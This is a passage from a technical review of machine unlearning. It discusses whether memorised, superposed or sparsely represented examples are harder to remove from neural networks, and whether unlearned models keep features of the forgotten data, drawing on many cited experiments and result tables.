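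| 0 | 0.002 ± 0.001 | 0.002 ± 0.000 | 0.002 ± 0.000 |
| 100 | 0.07 ± 0.09 | 0.04 ± 0.05 | 0.07 ± 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.07 ± 0.08 | 0.16 ± 0.17 | 0.63 ± 0.56 |
| 300 | 0.39 ± 0.43 | 0.56 ± 0.56 | 1.49 ± 0.98 |
| 400 | 1.44 ± 1.56 | 2.39 ± 1.28 | 5.51 ± 1.87 |
| 450 | 2.50 ± 2.35 | 2.93 ± 1.29 | 5.58 ± 1.84 |

The loss rose fastest at the highest noise level. The two lower levels are hard to tell apart, because the results varied widely between runs and the order of the means changed several times in the first 250 steps. This is evidence that very noisy data made forgetting faster, but not that forgetting sped up steadily as noise increased.

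The experiment also compares whole networks, not examples within one network. At a variance of 0.5, every image is noisy, including the retained ones, so we can't tell from the result whether an odd photograph is easier to remove than a typical one in the same training set.

### What the stability argument assumes

Chang and Khanna assume that the gradient at the optimum is zero on each example, not just on average. Block and colleagues showed that gradient methods then have no gradient to follow, so Chang and Khanna start the weights a small random distance from the optimum. The assumption is reasonable for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, as those in the CIFAR-10 experiment did.

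The theory also treats the loss as quadratic, which is usually a good approximation near an optimum. The approximation becomes less reliable as the weights move away from the optimum, as they are meant to in unlearning.

The most questionable assumption is that a network has successfully forgotten an example once its weights leave the optimum. Chang and Khanna defend this by noting that many researchers judge unlearning by the forget loss or by how far the weights have moved. But weights can leave the optimum in a direction that ruins the network's performance on every image. For a typical image, even a rise in loss limited to that image may be a mistake, because a network retrained without it would still classify it correctly.

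### Do memorised examples really use separate directions?

Research outside unlearning supports the idea that memorised examples share little curvature. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) argues that each memorised example has sharp curvature, but in a direction that varies between examples. When curvature is averaged over many examples, these directions look almost flat, while directions that many examples share keep a moderate curvature.

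They tested this on OLMo-2, a language model with seven billion weights, by removing the parts of its weights that lay in low-curvature directions. The edited model reproduced much less memorised text. It could still handle general logical reasoning but got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, so the method does not fully separate memorisation from other abilities.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, found a similar separation in an image classifier. They added 500 images of pure noise with random labels to CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-20, which could learn the noise images only by memorising them. They then kept only the part of the first layer's weights that lay in the roughly 45 directions with the greatest average effect on the network's output. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed close to its maximum,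 but the network gave fewer than 30% of the noise images the labels it had been trained on.

The same treatment failed in the last layer, where accuracy on the noise images rose and fell together with accuracy on ordinary ones. Bernstein and colleagues stress that their method cannot delete chosen examples, since it suppresses memorised content as a whole. Their results support the geometry that Chang and Khanna describe, at least in some layers, but are not a test of unlearning.

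### How both findings can hold

Zhao and colleagues measure how far the unlearned network ends up from a retrained one, while Chang and Khanna measure how fast the forget loss rises. Memorised examples may therefore be harder to unlearn than typical ones by the first measure and easier by the second.

Zhao and colleagues found both effects. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 54 points on the most memorised images and by less than one point on the least memorised, while accuracy on the retained data stayed at 98% to 99% in both cases. The memorised images were much easier to forget, but the network ended 22 points from its target on them, compared with about half a point on the typical ones.

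Zhao and colleagues tuned each method separately for each group, so the fall in accuracy is not a perfectly fair test of how easily the network forgets. But when they unlearned the groups one after another, they also found it hard to lower accuracy on the least memorised images and keep it low. This is consistent with the idea that typical examples are hard to unlearn.

A random forget set can hide these differences, because most of its images are typical and leaving the network unchanged already gives a good score. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) proposes splitting the forget set into groups by memorisation score and reporting results for each. It concerns networks trained across many devices without pooling their data, but the same check would work for ordinary training.

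### Unusual pictures and wrong labels

An image can have a high memorisation score because the picture is unusual or because its label is wrong. The two-example linear model shows why these cases differ. In that model, the output on a forgotten example after retraining equals its overlap with the retained one, here a cat with the label 1. The table compares a correctly labelled ordinary cat with an unusual one and with an ordinary one labelled −1, for "horse":

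| Forgotten example | Overlap | Original output | Output after retraining | Change in output | Length of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat, correct label | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Unusual cat, correct label | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary cat, wrong label | 0.8 | −1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.00 |

To match retraining, the model's output must change nine times as much on the mislabelled cat as on the correctly labelled one, although the two pictures have the same features. The change for the unusual cat falls in between, and its new output of 0.1 is almost undecided.

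The coherence argument applies to the unusual cat but not to the mislabelled one. In a linear model with squared error, curvature depends on an example's features, not its label, so the mislabelled cat is exactly as coherent with its neighbour as the ordinary cat is. A classifier may still forget the wrong label easily, because raising the loss on the mislabelled cat pushes its score towards "cat". The overlap moves the retained cat's score in the same direction, which does no harm. Raising the loss on a correctly labelled cat instead pushes both scores towards "horse".

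Deep networks can learn separate features for a mislabelled image, so the linear model may overstate the difference. Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the training images wrong labels and found that keeping only the most influential directions in some layers partly restored the correct labels. The network had apparently stored some of the wrong labels separately from what it learned about the rest of the class.

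Memorised examples also differ in how much they affect the network's answers on other images. Triantafillou and colleagues call this cross-influence, and measure it by the change in accuracy on one example when another is left out of training. Removing a mislabelled photograph of a cat may barely change accuracy on other images. But if a dataset has only one photograph of a hairless cat, a network retrained without it may also do worse on new pictures of hairless cats. A network produced by an unlearning method that matches retraining should do worse on them too, so a loss of accuracy on other images is not always a fault in the method.

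### Memorisation is not the same as entanglement

Zhao and colleagues also calculated entanglement scores for the three groups:

| Dataset | Least memorised | Middle | Most memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21,134 | 32,786 | 14,737 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30,029 | 58,683 | 20,529 |

All the scores are high. The most memorised group has the lowest score on both datasets, although it was the hardest to unlearn with most methods. Zhao and colleagues conclude that memorisation and entanglement are distinct factors.

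That conclusion is probably right, but the scores are weak evidence for it. Even a random set of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images would score roughly 13,000, and the scores don't show whether a particular memorised image is isolated or surrounded by retained ones.

The mislabelled cat and the unusual cat are a clearer reason to treat memorisation and overlap separately, since both are memorised but only the mislabelled one has close neighbours in the retain set. An experiment could compare a forget set of mislabelled examples with one of unusual examples, matched on memorisation score. If overlap has an effect of its own, unlearning methods should behave differently on the two sets.

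## Are dense representations harder to unlearn from than sparse ones?

A memorised example may be easy to remove if the network stores it in directions of its own, which depends partly on how dense the network's representations are. In a dense representation, most units are active for most inputs, so each unit helps represent many examples. *Low Compute Unlearning via Sparse Representations* (Shah, Träuble and colleagues, 2023) argues that this makes unlearning hard, while extremely sparse representations make it trivial. The idea is plausible, but the experiments so far change too many things besides density to confirm it.

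### Three kinds of sparsity

Researchers use "sparse" for three properties. A feature is sparse if it is rare in the data, like hairlessness in cat photographs. Activations are sparse if each input switches on only a few units. Weights are sparse if most of them are zero, usually because someone pruned the network by deleting the small ones.

Sparse weights and rare features don't guarantee sparse activations. A pruned network can still have most of its units active for every image. Rare features can make activations denser, because a network can save space by storing several of them in the same units.

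### Three features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. When the features were common, the networks stored only the most important ones, each in its own dimension. When the features were rare, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions by using overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition.

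For three equally important features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network reads a feature by taking the inner product of the activations with that feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the network correctly recovers A alone. If A and B are both present, it recovers each at half strength. This error matters little when the features are rare. If each appears independently in 1% of inputs, A and B appear together in only 0.01%.

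Setting the first number to zero deletes A, but it also lowers the readings for B and C from 1 to 0.75. Rescaling the outputs would fix that, but it wouldn't help when B and C appear together. Both readings were at half strength in that case before the deletion. Afterwards, the activations for B and C cancel to (0, 0), and no later layer can recover them.

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) tested a more extreme case, in which networks stored 16 features in four dimensions, with features A and B in exactly opposite directions. The table gives averages over 30 networks. Detection is the probability that the network's output for B is higher on an input with B than on one without, so 0.5 is chance.

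| Edit | Detection of B | Squared error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Delete B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| Train only B's output to stay near zero | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

Deleting the direction removed B but more than doubled the error on A. Suppressing B's output didn't harm A, but it left the information in place, and restoring the output's old bias, a single number, brought detection back to 0.820. With the stored directions fixed, unlearning B meant either damaging A or leaving some of B's influence behind.

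When Samanta and colleagues let the stored directions change too, B's direction shrank to about 1% of its length, and restoring the bias no longer helped. A more flexible classifier could still detect B from the activations, though less reliably than before. Training only the other outputs shrank B's direction just as much, because B's signal interfered with them. But the direction did not change when B was absent from the inputs, which is closer to the case of a retain set without the forgotten content.

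### Does superposition explain the damage in real networks?

If superposition tends to make unrelated features share a direction, unlearning could harm content that nobody would think to check. When Samanta and colleagues let networks learn their own feature directions, the directions for A and B were nearly opposite in 5% of runs if the features occurred independently, and in 48% under the setting that most reduced how often they appeared together. That setting also changed how common the features were, which may explain part of the difference.

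Dolgova and Stich found that unlearning did the most harm on the images most similar to the forget set. Shared features explain this without superposition, since two images of cats both show pointed ears regardless of how many dimensions the network has.

The activations for two people or things can align because the two are similar or because the model has too few dimensions to represent them separately, and these explanations are easy to confuse. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) calls two people or things "superposed" in a language model if their activations align beyond a threshold in at least one layer, and argues that unlearning one therefore disturbs the other. But two novelists might meet this definition because both are novelists.

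Unlearning usually edits weights rather than activations, so overlap in the activations causes damage only if it also appears in the weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue that it must in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note that they ask readers to treat with low confidence. If a network stores two features in opposite directions and has to double both, it can use the same weight for both. Changing that weight to alter one feature then alters the other too.

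Traces of unlearned material can survive even when it shares no inputs with the material that is kept. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to recognise several logical clauses, each requiring a separate group of inputs to be on. Researchers can read the clauses directly from the weights of such a network. Gradient ascent stopped the networks from recognising one clause but hardly changed the pattern of weights that encoded it. Further training on the other clauses alone restored recognition of the unlearned clause in 46% of runs. The clauses may still have shared hidden units.

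### Storing data points or shared features

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of toy network on limited data. The data had 10,000 possible features, each present in about one example in 1,000, and the network had only two dimensions to store them in.

With few training examples, the network gave each example its own direction, evenly spaced around a circle. With about 5,000 or more, it stored five of the features in directions that formed a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. In between, the arrangement was messy, and the error on new data rose before it fell.

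Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose replication appears with the paper, found that networks switched to shared features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times. The pattern was less clear in networks with more dimensions. He also repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000, and the network stored that example in place of one of the five shared features.

These experiments suggest when unlearning might be easy, although they did not involve unlearning. If an example has its own direction, deleting that direction removes nothing that the network uses for new inputs. If the network has stored only shared features, it may contain little that is specific to the example, and removing a shared feature harms every input that uses it.

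An example can have its own direction and still overlap heavily with others. If 30 examples are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are 12 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Removing one without affecting its neighbours would be very hard, even though the network has memorised each example individually.

#### Separating memorised digits from ordinary ones

In a comment on the paper, Chris Olah proposed a measure called maximal data dimensionality and tried it on a network that classifies MNIST digits. Write $h_i$ for the activations on digit $i$. The measure searches for the direction $v$ along which that digit stands out most from the training set:

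$$D^*_i = \max_v \frac{(v\cdot h_i)^2}{\sum_j (v\cdot h_j)^2}.$$

Suppose two digits have activations (1, 0) and a third has (0, 1). The first two share a direction and score 0.5 each, while the third has a direction to itself and scores 1. The scores add up to the number of dimensions the activations span, so with 512 units and 50,000 digits, the average score is at most about 0.01.

On MNIST, a few digits scored high, which suggests that the network had memorised them. Most scored in the middle, as expected if the network represents them with shared features, and a few very unusual ones scored low. An edit along a high-scoring digit's best direction should barely affect other digits, so the measure might identify examples that are easy to remove. This is a guess, because the experiment did not delete any digits.

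A replication also gives reason to doubt that the measure detects memorisation. The scores followed nearly the same curve before and after training, and misclassified training digits appeared at every score level. The measure may partly reflect how unusual the pixels are.

### Unlearning by deleting table entries

Shah and colleagues built sparse activations into the network from the start, using a design called a discrete key-value bottleneck. It works as follows:

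1. A pretrained network, which stays frozen, turns the image into an embedding.
2. The bottleneck projects the embedding into 256 short vectors. It compares each with the 4,096 keys in a separate table and selects the nearest.
3. Every key has a value attached. The average of the selected values gives the score for each class.

Training on an image changes only the values selected for that image. There are about a million key-value pairs, so two very different images mostly change different values. To unlearn a class, Shah and colleagues ran its training images through the network, counted how often each pair was selected, and blocked the pairs selected most often. This method needs no further training.

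With CIFAR-10 and an encoder from the image model CLIP, blocking 180,000 pairs cut test accuracy on the forgotten class from 96.5% to 0%. Accuracy on the other classes rose from 92.6% to 92.9%. Across four datasets and two encoders, accuracy on the forgotten class always fell to 0%, and accuracy on the other classes stayed within 0.5% of its original value.

The sparse bottleneck had at most a small advantage over a dense model. Shah and colleagues replaced the bottleneck with an ordinary linear layer on the same frozen encoder and applied fine-tuning, NegGrad+ and SCRUB. These methods also removed the class almost completely, and the largest loss on the other classes was about 3%. The frozen encoder probably separates the classes well already, which would make the task fairly easy for both models. Unlearning also leaves the encoder unchanged, so any information it holds about the class remains.

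The bottleneck's effect on accuracy is unclear. On CIFAR-100, the CLIP version scored 78.4% with the bottleneck and 78.5% with the linear layer, but the researchers deliberately trained the two to similar levels. They acknowledge that a bottleneck can reduce accuracy. Accuracy on the rest of CIFAR-100 also fell sharply once they removed more than six to eight classes.

They also say that the method does not suit individual examples. Blocking the pairs that one cat photograph selects makes the network use the next-nearest keys, which mostly belong to other cats, so it still answers "cat". By the retraining standard, that is often the right answer. Because the keys and encoder are fixed, the photograph could have affected the values that the network now uses only indirectly, by changing the errors on other images during training. The bottleneck may therefore suit removing single examples better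 than its designers suggest, although blocking the pairs also discards whatever training on other cat images stored there. There seem to be no later independent tests of the design.

### Pruning weights before unlearning

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, deleted the smallest 95% of a ResNet-18's weights and then applied standard unlearning methods. One of these, influence unlearning, estimates directly how the weights would change without the forget set. These are the results for removing one class of CIFAR-10, averaged over the ten classes:

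| Method | Forgotten images misclassified: dense | Pruned | Retain accuracy: dense | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Fine-tuning | 22.5% | 73.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 93.1% | 98.1% | 92.6% | 87.7% |
| Influence unlearning | 87.8% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 97.2% |

Pruning made every method forget more, but with gradient ascent, retain accuracy also fell by another five points, and by ten on CIFAR-100. If pruning had reduced the overlap between examples, gradient ascent should have done less damage. The researchers used the same step size for gradient ascent on CIFAR-10 at every level of pruning, so the same edit may have had a larger effect on a network with fewer weights. When they removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10 instead, pruning raised retain accuracy after gradient ascent from 93.3% to 95.4%.

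Jia and colleagues support pruning with an upper bound on the distance between the weights gradient ascent produces and the retrained weights. The bound shrinks as fewer weights remain, but it doesn't measure whether the forget and retain sets use the same weights.

Pruning reduced the retrained network's test accuracy by one to three points on CIFAR-10 and four to five on CIFAR-100. The fine-tuned networks lost no accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about two points on CIFAR-100.

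The pruning method matters too. Repeatedly training and pruning gives the most accurate sparse networks, but it did not help unlearning. Jia and colleagues attribute this to how heavily the choice of which weights to keep depends on the training data, including the forget set. They also tried penalizing large weights during fine-tuning instead of pruning first. When the data to forget was a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the best version almost exactly matched retraining in accuracy on the forget set, but its test accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 94.4% for retraining.

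### Removing features with sparse autoencoders

Another approach looks for sparse features inside a dense model without changing the model's weights. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a layer's activations using a few features from a large dictionary, then rebuilds the activations from those features. If one feature responds mainly to dangerous biology, researchers can change its value before the autoencoder rebuilds the activations.

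In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on two Gemma models with two billion weights each. They used multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, keeping only those that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options.

One feature responded to text about natural selection and adaptation. Setting it to zero had no effect on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, and the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 0.99. Forcing the feature to about −20 made the model give one particular wrong answer a similarly high probability. That looks more like pushing the model towards a different answer than deleting its knowledge.

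Changing 10 to 20 features at once affected many more questions. At similar levels of forgetting, this hurt performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but hurt performance on ordinary web text less. In one of the two models, pushing the activations in random directions whenever the biology features were active worked just as well, so the features in that model seem to have served mainly to detect the topic. The method does not change the weights, so anyone who removes the autoencoder gets the original model back.

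*Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (Hatua, Cano and Subudhi, 2026) describes work from 2025 that tried to address some of these problems. Khoriaty and colleagues and Muhamed and colleagues changed the features only under certain conditions, as a guardrail. Wang and colleagues used the features to choose directions for permanently editing the weights. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) later applied a similar idea to robots, using sparse features to identify unreliable behaviour and set targets for unlearning it.

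Hatua and colleagues themselves asked whether larger dictionaries separate forgotten and retained content better. They fine-tuned four language models on invented author profiles, then weakened the 50 to 500 features most specific to one author. They measured selectivity, the rise in loss on that author divided by the rise on the others:

| Dictionary size | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
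|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 16,000 | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 64,000 | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries clearly helped the two largest models. The overlap, meaning the share of features active for both the forgotten and the retained authors, also fell in those models, as expected if the dictionary was separating the authors better. But changes in overlap only loosely tracked changes in selectivity. Among the most author-specific features, the overlap fell by about half in GPT-2 Medium, where selectivity improved only modestly. In Llama, overlap rose slightly between the two smaller sizes in the table, while selectivity also rose.

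The size of the edit may be part of the explanation. Weakening 500 features changes 12% of the smallest dictionary but less than 1% of the largest, so the edit may be gentler in the largest. Selectivity can't show this because it is a ratio, which can be the same for a large rise in loss and a tiny one.

### Simple and complex datasets

If dense representations make unlearning harder, simple pictures such as digits should be easier to unlearn than varied photographs, because a network needs fewer features to classify them. Jia and colleagues ran the same methods on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These are the results for unpruned networks:

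| | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Removing a random tenth: forgotten images misclassified** | | | |
| Retraining | 4.9% | 5.4% | 24.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.3% | 6.8% | 0.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.0% | 7.5% | 0.04% |
| **Removing one class with gradient ascent** | | | |
| Forgotten images misclassified | 83.9% | 93.1% | 81.5% |
| Retain accuracy | 99.6% | 92.6% | 90.3% |

For the random tenth, CIFAR-100 looks by far the hardest because the methods forgot almost nothing there. Retain accuracy stayed above 99.9%, so damage to neighbours was not the problem. The methods forgot more on CIFAR-10 but also lowered retain accuracy to between 93% and 97%, which suggests that the settings were harsher there.

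Results from removing a class support the idea better. Gradient ascent caused similar amounts of forgetting on SVHN and CIFAR-100, but it reduced retain accuracy by less than half a point on SVHN and by nearly ten points on CIFAR-100.

Dolgova and Stich's results on MNIST show that even very simple images can have entangled classes. Zhao and colleagues used different forget sets and measures on Tiny-ImageNet, so comparing the two studies' scores can't show which dataset is harder to unlearn from.

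Jia and colleagues did not measure how dense the representations were, and the datasets differ in other ways that could explain the gap. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as SVHN or CIFAR-10, and many of them are similar, such as different kinds of tree. Removing one class deletes about 1% of the images in CIFAR-100, compared with about 10% in the other two datasets. Tiny-ImageNet has larger images and even more classes.

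The number of images per class may matter most for the random tenth. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet have 500 training images per class, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000. In Jermyn's toy networks, shared features appeared only after the network had trained on each one about ten times. With only 500 images per class, many unusual features may fall below a similar threshold, so that the network memorises the images that contain them. A network retrained without those images would then misclassify many of them, whether its representation is dense or sparse.

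## Does a model that behaves like the retrained one also have its features?

The usual measures of unlearning depend only on a network's answers, and quite different embeddings can lead to the same answers. A network can therefore give the same answers as the retrained one on every test image and still represent the deleted images differently.

### The same answers from different embeddings

A retrained network and an unlearned network could each score two photographs, one of a cat and one of a fox, for how "furry" the animal is. In the retrained network, the cat's embedding is (1, 0), the fox's is (0, 1), and the last layer's weights are (1, 1), so both photographs score 1. In the unlearned network, both embeddings are (1, 0) and the weights are (1, 0), so both photographs also score 1.

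If we now train only the last layer of each network on the cat for one step, enough to raise the cat's score by 0.1, the retrained network's weights become (1.1, 1) and its fox score stays at 1. The unlearned network's weights become (1.1, 0) and its fox score rises to 1.1, so the two networks no longer agree.

Dolgova and colleagues prove the general version. Write $\phi_r$ and $\phi_u$ for the embeddings of the retrained and unlearned networks. If the two agree on every input and their last layers then train for one step on example $i$, the gap that opens on example $j$ is proportional to

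$$\phi_r(x_i)\cdot\phi_r(x_j) - \phi_u(x_i)\cdot\phi_u(x_j).$$

The networks still agree after every such step only if all these inner products match, so the embeddings must be the same apart from a rotation or reflection. This matters because companies keep training their models, on new data or to meet the next deletion request.

### Forgotten classes stay separable

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, looked for forgotten classes in the embeddings. They used a linear probe: they froze the unlearned network, discarded its last layer, and trained a new one on all the training images, including the forgotten class. These are the results for a ResNet-18 after unlearning one class, as percentages of that class's test images labelled correctly:

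| Network | CIFAR-10: own last layer | CIFAR-10: new last layer | CIFAR-100: own last layer | CIFAR-100: new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 77.4 | 0.0 | 85.2 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 67.2 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 | 0.2 | 72.4 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 | 0.0 | 79.0 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 92.6 | 0.0 | 77.8 |

Judged by their outputs, the models produced by all four methods had forgotten the class almost perfectly. But with a new last layer, the models from random labelling and SalUn did nearly as well on CIFAR-10 as the original network.

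Gao and colleagues trace this to the last layer. Late in training, a classifier's embeddings for each class cluster tightly around their mean, and the last layer's weights for that class point towards the mean. After unlearning, the forgotten class's embeddings were still clustered, but the weights for that class no longer pointed towards them. Gao and colleagues prove that if the embeddings stay fixed, gradient ascent turns these weights to point directly away from the class mean.

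They then repeated the unlearning while updating only the last layer. Random labelling still cut accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to zero, and accuracy on the other classes was 93.4%, slightly higher than the 92.9% from updating the whole network. The embeddings were identical to the original network's, but the usual accuracy tests did not detect this.

### The retrained network separates them too

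The retrained network never trained on the forgotten class, yet with a new last layer it could identify 77.4% of that class's images on CIFAR-10. Gao and colleagues explain this by transfer, meaning that features learned for some classes also describe others. A network that has learned about fur and ears from dogs and horses can recognize cats once it is given labelled cat images.

Their CIFAR-100 results fit this explanation. When they removed one class but kept the four related classes in its broader category, the retrained network reached 85.2%. When they removed two whole categories, or ten classes, it reached only 60.9%. With no closely related classes left in the training data, fewer of the learned features suited the missing classes.

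Oddly, 85.2% is higher than the original network's 75.0%. Part of the reason may be that the measure counts only images of the forgotten class, so a new last layer that predicts this class too readily scores higher.

A linear probe therefore measures how easily someone with labelled examples could teach the network the class. This matters to anyone who wants the concept gone, but it does not show that the deleted images still influence the network. Under the retraining standard, separability counts as residual influence only when it exceeds that of the retrained network. On CIFAR-10, random labelling and SalUn are about 15 points above the retrained network, while NegGrad+ and SCRUB are below it. On CIFAR-100, all four methods are below it.

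The baseline also varies a great deal between studies, so a probe result means little without a retrained network tested in the same way. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) used the same type of network on CIFAR-10, and its probe recovered 91.8% of the forgotten class from the retrained network and 98.0% after SalUn. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports 45.1% for a retrained network and 98.2% for the original. In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026), retrained networks ranged from 54% to 83% across datasets, so the study reports each method's difference from retraining. It leaves MNIST out of that comparison because every method scored above 97% there.

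The probe's training data matters just as much. When Dolgova and colleagues trained new last layers on only the retained classes, accuracy on the forgotten classes was zero for every method, including one whose original last layer still labelled all the forgotten images correctly.

#### Different measures of the embeddings can disagree

Habbati and colleagues also tried a simpler test. They averaged the embeddings of five images from the forgotten class, then counted how many of the class's other images were closer to that average than to any other class's average.

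| Forgotten images recovered from five examples | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Retrained network | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network with random weights | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-100, SalUn appears to match retraining exactly on the five-example test, but there was still a five-point gap on the linear probe (92.5% for SalUn against 87.4% for retraining). The match depended on which layers were edited. When the researchers froze the last block and last layer and updated only the earlier ones, the network still gave almost no correct answers on the forgotten class and the probe result hardly changed, but the five-example result rose to 59.0%. Editing the late layers can therefore bring one measure of the embeddings to the retrained level while leaving the class as separable as before.

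SalUn's choice of weights made no detectable difference to the probe results. When Habbati and colleagues replaced the selected weights with an equal number chosen at random, the results differed by less than half a point on both datasets. Most of the gradient was in the late layers before any selection, so both versions edited much the same part of the network.

### How far should the embeddings move?

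Some researchers treat any similarity to the original network as a failure. Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Erase at the Core*, removed 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and measured similarity to the original network with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the inner products between embeddings in one network with those in another. A score of 100 means the embeddings match apart from rotation and overall scale. They count lower scores as better, even though the retrained network itself scored 86.2.

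Several methods stayed too close to the original model, scoring 96 to 97. SalUn and random labelling went far past the target, to 9.1 and 3.4, and their accuracy on the retained training images fell to 40% and 10%. Lee and colleagues' method scored 38.7, so by this measure it was further from the retrained model than the methods that stayed close to the original. On another measure, which estimates how much information the embeddings carry about the forgotten labels, it was the closest to the retrained model of all the methods tested.

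Gao and colleagues also aim for lower probe accuracy than the retrained network's. They tie the last layer's weights to the class means, so that unlearning cannot succeed just by rotating those weights. Combined with one existing method, this cut the probe's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 31%. That is better than retraining if the goal is to remove the concept, but worse if it is to remove only the examples.

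A single retrained network may also be a poor reference. Dolgova and colleagues found that two independently retrained ResNet-56 networks were not very similar by CKA, and that one unlearned network was about as similar to a retrained network as another retrained network was.

### Suppression or deletion?

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, looked inside the middle layers. They call information suppressed if it survives there and only the output hides it, and deleted if it is gone from every layer. They took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a very large image collection, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and unlearned the class "bird" with 12 methods. Their test has four steps:

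1. Use a sparse autoencoder to find the 20 features in a layer that best indicate birds.
2. Run each bird picture through both the original and the unlearned network.
3. Change the unlearned network's value for each of those features from $h_u$ to $h_u + 10\,(h_o - h_u)$, where $h_o$ is the original network's value.
4. Let the remaining layers of the unlearned network produce an answer.

If the network answers "bird" again, Jang and colleagues conclude that unlearning had only suppressed the information. They tested three layers, with these results for layer 9:

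| Method | Birds recognised after unlearning | After inserting the features |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0% | 99.6% |
| Random labels | 0% | 100% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100% |
| SalUn | 0% | 72.8% |
| EU-K (resets some layers) | 0% | 0% |

They classify most of the methods as suppression and EU-K as deletion. They attribute the result for retraining to features from pretraining. This is plausible because their "retrained" network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which contains many birds, and repeated only the fine-tuning, this time leaving out the birds.

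A more basic weakness is that the test inserts the original network's values and amplifies them tenfold. The retrained network had no pictures labelled "bird" in its fine-tuning data, yet it answered "bird" almost every time in the test. So the test shows that the later layers respond to the inserted values, but not that the network's own activations still contained them.

The test can also count intact features as deleted. If the unlearned network's bird features are identical to the original's, then $h_o - h_u$ is zero and step 3 changes nothing. A network that unlearned birds only by changing its last layer would therefore stay at 0% and count as deletion, even though all its bird features remain. If the layers that EU-K resets all come after the tested ones, its 0% may have the same explanation.

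### Erased clauses that come back

Relearning speed is another measure of what remains after unlearning. If a network relearns an ability faster than a comparable network learns it for the first time, the unlearning probably left something behind. Kodama and colleagues tested this in their two-layer networks, which recognise logical clauses such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". They erased one clause, trained the network further, and counted the steps, up to 60, until it again recognised the clause 80% of the time.

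| Erasure method | Further training on | Median steps, separate variables | Runs that never recovered | Median steps, shared variables | Runs that never recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Erased clause | 7 | 0% | 6 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | Other clauses | 37 | 54% | 25 | 17% |
| Task vectors | Erased clause | 10 | 0% | 5 | 0% |
| Task vectors | Other clauses | 14 | 17% | 6 | 0% |
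| Distillation | Erased clause | 17 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Distillation | Other clauses | – | 100% | 59 | 94% |

Distillation here means training a new network, from random weights, to copy the original's answers on everything except the erased clause. The new network is close to a retrained one, so it is a useful control. It could learn the erased clause from direct examples, but it almost never learned it from training on the other clauses. The recoveries after gradient ascent and task vectors must therefore depend on something those methods left in the weights.

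In the last two columns, some clauses shared input variables. This hardly affected how far or in which direction the weights moved during recovery. For task vectors, the average movement was between 0.16 and 0.19 in both settings when the networks trained on other clauses. But recovery from the other clauses was faster and more reliable with shared variables. Overlap may be the reason, since training on one clause then also updates weights that the erased clause uses. However, the erasure was also a smaller edit in the shared setting, which would make it easier to undo even without overlap.

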